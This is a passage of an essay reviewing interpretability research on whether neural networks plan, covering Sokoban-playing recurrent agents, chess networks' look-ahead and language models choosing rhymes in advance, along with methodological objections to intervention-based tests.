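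The researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as success, and needs a baseline for the success rate. Adding any large set of numbers to a network's activations disturbs it, and a disturbed agent may wander into the corner by chance, so a common control is to add random numbers of the same overall size. If the probe's weights send the agent to the key far more often than the random numbers do, and the agent then carries on to the goal, disturbance alone can't explain the result.

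The Othello researchers made a similar change to a state belief when they switched a disc from "yours" to "mine". The most detailed work on plans uses the puzzle Sokoban.

### A model-free network that acted like a planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. A typical level has four boxes and four targets.

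In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Their design, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before every move, the network updates each square's numbers several times, mainly from those of the squares around it.

Although the network was model-free, it behaved as if it were planning. Guez and colleagues found that it could solve levels with more boxes than its training levels had. It also solved more levels if the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents of this kind outperform MuZero, a well-known model-based agent, at Sokoban.

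Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network moves in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute, and that training encourages this. They could also predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its activations. None of this behaviour proves that the network plans, because a large collection of learnt rules of thumb might also work better with more computation.

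### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. Definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit world model, which would have ruled out a model-free agent from the start.

The evaluation condition is the closest of the three to a means-end belief, because an agent that drops a route that doesn't get the box to the target must somehow register that the route isn't a way to get the box there. This condition is also the hardest to test.

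The network they studied solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of the kind it was trained on. They guessed that it would store a plan square by square, so they trained probes for two properties of each square. One was whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The other was whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. For each property, the probe had to choose between up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels depended on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level had ended.

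For each square, a probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for it. The probe had 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle. These probes did much better than probes that read the board itself, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped.

The network seems to store something more like a direction on each square, showing which way the next box there will go, than a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". If it stored a list, a probe should be able to read the action it will take in three or four steps. Even with 10,240 weights, probes for these later actions did only a little better than probes on the board.

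The researchers watched plans develop by drawing the decoded arrows after each round of computation. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. Several routes often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and the arrows soon changed to a longer route. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could reach no other target, and the arrows for the other box switched to a different target.

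The researchers also changed some levels while the agent was playing. When they put a wall across a planned route, the arrows re-formed along another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in some cases but not others. A planner that reconsidered all its options at every step would have taken the shortcut each time. Bush and colleagues suggest the network may treat some routes as finished. They designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does.

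Some of the oddest levels had no agent in them at all. The arrows still connected boxes to targets, although nobody was there to push. This is hard to explain if the arrows are only a forecast of the agent's next few moves, and easy to explain if the network searches for routes whenever it meets a box and a target. (In some of these levels the plan later faded away, which the researchers couldn't explain.)

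When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan predicted its later actions steadily better. They also built levels in which a box and a target stood at the far end of a corridor, with another box and target at its entrance. The tempting move, pushing the near box onto the near target, blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that spreads a few squares at a time from the far end. If the agent were following rules of thumb, there would be no obvious reason for the length to matter.

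### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the agent chose a route for itself, and in another 200 it chose a route for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

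| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe's weights (%) | Agent's path, random weights (%) | Box's path, probe's weights (%) | Box's path, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights did surprisingly well at changing the agent's own path. In the third layer they worked in 27.8 per cent of levels on average, but the five sets varied so much (standard deviation 37.9 points) that at least one must have worked in more than two-thirds. Perhaps some random changes act like an obstacle when they cover the whole short route. The result for boxes in the third layer is more convincing, because random weights almost never produced it.

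The researchers marked only the first square of the long route. When they decoded the plan four steps later, the arrows ran along the rest of the route, so the network had apparently worked out a new plan that fitted the change. This is like recommending the newspaper rather than the apple in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the agent chooses means to an end. It used 200 corridor levels like those described above, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. In one version, the researchers added an arrow for the agent stepping into the corridor, but added nothing about the near box. The agent can only step into the corridor if it hasn't blocked the entrance with that box. The arrow let the agent solve levels it had failed before, and worked very well when added in the second layer. The agent had to push the box out of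 the way first, which the arrow didn't specify, so changing a later step in the plan also changed an earlier one.

### The circuit that draws the arrows

These experiments show that the arrows matter, but not how the network produces them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. That network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for each square of the board. They inspected the channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they called path channels, represent routes. One path channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will go right.

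Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later moves. This lets the network plan for one box to cross a square going right and another to cross it later going down. The network keeps the second box's plan in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

The researchers checked their labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute those channels from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent when done to all 59 path channels, by 41.3 per cent when done to 37 path channels picked at random, and by 10.5 per cent when done to the 37 other channels.

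The network's weights show how it builds a route:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by starting short stretches of arrows next to them.
2. Other weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, lengthen these stretches. A right arrow on one square strengthens a right arrow on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Similar weights work backward from the targets.
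3. Weaker weights let a route turn, so it usually goes straight until something blocks it.
4. Walls produce negative values, which stop a route from growing into them. The extension kernels also carry these values back along the route and erase the arrows that led to a dead end.
5. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the fourth step by intervening on it. In one maze, a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall, and the network erased the route and tried another branch. When the researchers made the negative value at the wall positive, the bad route survived and the decoded plan went through the wall. They made the same change at many points in 512 levels. It prevented the erasure 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where negative values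 also serve other purposes.

The account also helped repair a failure. The network had trained on boards 10 squares wide, and on much larger boards its routes faded out before they connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let it solve a maze 40 squares wide. Multiplying all of its weights didn't work as well.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action by changing one kind of channel at a time. They succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time with the channels for box movements and 53.2 per cent with those for the agent's own movements, which matter only when it isn't pushing a box. With probes from earlier work, they succeeded 82.5 and 20.7 per cent of the time. They conclude that the probes had relied partly on channels that correlated with the plan but had no causal effect.

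The highest score, 99.7 per cent, came from changing channels that hold only the next action. But a high score for changing the next move is weak evidence of planning, because changing the output of the seventeen-row table just before the agent moved would succeed every time, even though the table has no plan. The experiments in which the agent went on to complete a different route are stronger evidence.

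### A way to the target or just the next few pushes?

An arrow by itself means little more than "from this square, push right". A row of the table also pairs a situation with a move, so a sceptic could say that the Sokoban network has just built a table inside itself.

But the table's moves reflect only what worked in training. The Sokoban network computes new arrows in each level, and tends to keep them only if they are part of a route connecting a box to a target. Whether a push leads to the target therefore affects the activations during play, as well as the training that produced them. For example, a new wall can remove an arrow several squares away because the arrow no longer leads anywhere useful.

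The network also has some of the contents of a world model. The extension kernels reflect where a box ends up after each push, and the negative values reflect that a box can't enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, although no engineer designed the network to have one. This information would count as tacit knowledge on the common-cause test, because the network applies the same weights at every square, and changing them would change its routes all over the board.

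The arrows clearly represent a plan. The best candidate for a means-end belief is a whole route, whose content is roughly "these pushes take this box to that target".

But the network seems to represent little else about the route. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then kept the longer one. When they left the long route missing three squares instead of two, it kept the short one. Normally the network picks short routes because they connect first, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. This doesn't rule out a means-end belief, since a person can believe that a road leads to town without knowing how long it is.

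Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The search they describe makes this reasonable. It is less clear that the network has a separate state that works like a desire to get boxes onto targets, because the attraction of targets is built into the weights that start routes at them.

Evans's requirement is also hard to meet, because the network uses its routes for only one project. A researcher could train a goal-conditioned version whose goal is sometimes to keep a box off a target, and see whether it uses the same routes to work out what to avoid. A researcher could also erase one target from the network's activations after the routes had formed. If the arrows leading to that target faded while the others stayed, that would be outcome devaluation inside the network.

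### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs have traditionally searched through possible moves and replies. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how good each legal move is, using 10 million games that the chess program Stockfish had evaluated. The transformer played the move with the highest predicted value, with no search program attached, and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess.

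This shows that a system can play very well without an explicit search. It does not settle whether the transformer looks ahead within its layers or evaluates positions using patterns it learnt partly from a program that does search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a different network, the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. They used puzzles in which the right move is good because of what the player can do after the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which that move no longer worked, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. This was especially likely to stop the network from choosing the right first move when the square was the one where the player's second move would land. A probe could also predict that second move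 with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network favoured a single line.

As in the Sokoban corridors, something about a later step affects an earlier one. But this shows only that the network uses information about one later move. Bush and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test for a wider capacity to plan, which they define as including the ability to form and evaluate whole plans.

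Two follow-ups had mixed results. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines, though this depends heavily on the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann et al., 2025) examines which moves each layer favoured. Later layers played better overall, but the network sometimes found the right answer to a puzzle in an early layer and dropped it in a later one. This would be surprising if the network were running a search that simply improves its best line as it goes.

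### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes a poem one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could in principle reach the end of a line before selecting a rhyming word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that go with a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit".

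When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The change affected the earlier words as well as the last one, much as the arrow into the corridor affected what the agent did with the box.

This is good evidence that the model had picked an ending and wrote towards it. But the experiment found only a state that stands for the goal, "rabbit", and none that represents certain words as a means of reaching it. Once the ending is active, the model may choose each word much as a goal-conditioned policy chooses each move. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt under study, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to any input.

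Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, did the same poem task by improvising, without choosing the ending first. When it wrote code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

Planning ability seems to depend on model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at simple planning, such as writing "an" rather than "a" because the next word was going to be "accountant". With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. So Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of a rhyme in advance is a poor guide to what language models do in general.

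### When a successful intervention proves too little

Changing a network's activations may put it into a state that it would never enter on its own. Its next actions might then show only how it can be made to behave. Bush and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the strength of their changes. Weak changes had little effect, moderate ones worked best, and strong ones worked less well, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Changing more squares along the long route made weak changes more effective and strong ones less effective.

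Random controls guard against this to some extent. The agent also went on to solve the level, which a badly disrupted network would rarely do. Copying activations from a real run, as Jenner and colleagues did, keeps each copied number realistic, but the combination of two runs may still never occur in practice. The analysis of the weights helps here because it also explains what the network does without intervention.

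Richens and colleagues object that testing for a world model in this way is circular. Researchers change the network's representation of the world and check whether its behaviour changes as it would if the world itself had changed. But the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent which responds well to enough changes must have a causal model. Expecting consistent responses is therefore close to assuming that the agent has the model the test was supposed to find.

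Researchers can observe whether the consistent responses occur rather than taking them for granted, which would make the charge of circularity decisive. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, copying activations at one layer never changed the move, so the test can fail completely and isn't circular. The charge does make failures harder to interpret, because a network might have a world model and still respond badly when researchers alter it. It applies less directly to the Sokoban experiments on routes, in which researchers changed a plan and checked whether the agent followed it.

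*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) presents a more troubling argument. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, then check that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this method can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They even found mappings that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

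This is again the problem of a probe that is too powerful. Richens and colleagues make the related point that when a method learns from labels, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Allowing only simple mappings is a natural way to reduce this risk. Bush and colleagues used the same 160 weights for every square of the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues read their routes directly from single channels, so neither mapping could easily produce a plan that wasn't in the network. But researchers need to justify what they count as simple. If they allow only linear mappings, they might miss a plan that the network uses, and if they allow more complex ones, they might find plans in any network. The evidence for a plan is stronger if the mapping works on levels that weren't used to fit it, and if an equally simple mapping fails on an untrained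 network.

Even if the Sokoban results survive all of these objections, they concern a small family of networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four other networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. Bush and colleagues found arrows in two variants of the design and, in preliminary work, in a more ordinary network with no memory between moves. But all of these networks lay out their activations like the board, and Sokoban's boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

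The results show that model-free training can produce a plan that guides action. They don't show that skill at Sokoban requires one. To test that, a researcher would have to look for an equally good player without a plan, because successful interventions on a DRC network can't show that such a player is impossible. A system can sometimes rhyme without planning ahead, as Gemma 2 2B does by looking for its rhyme when it reaches the end of the line.
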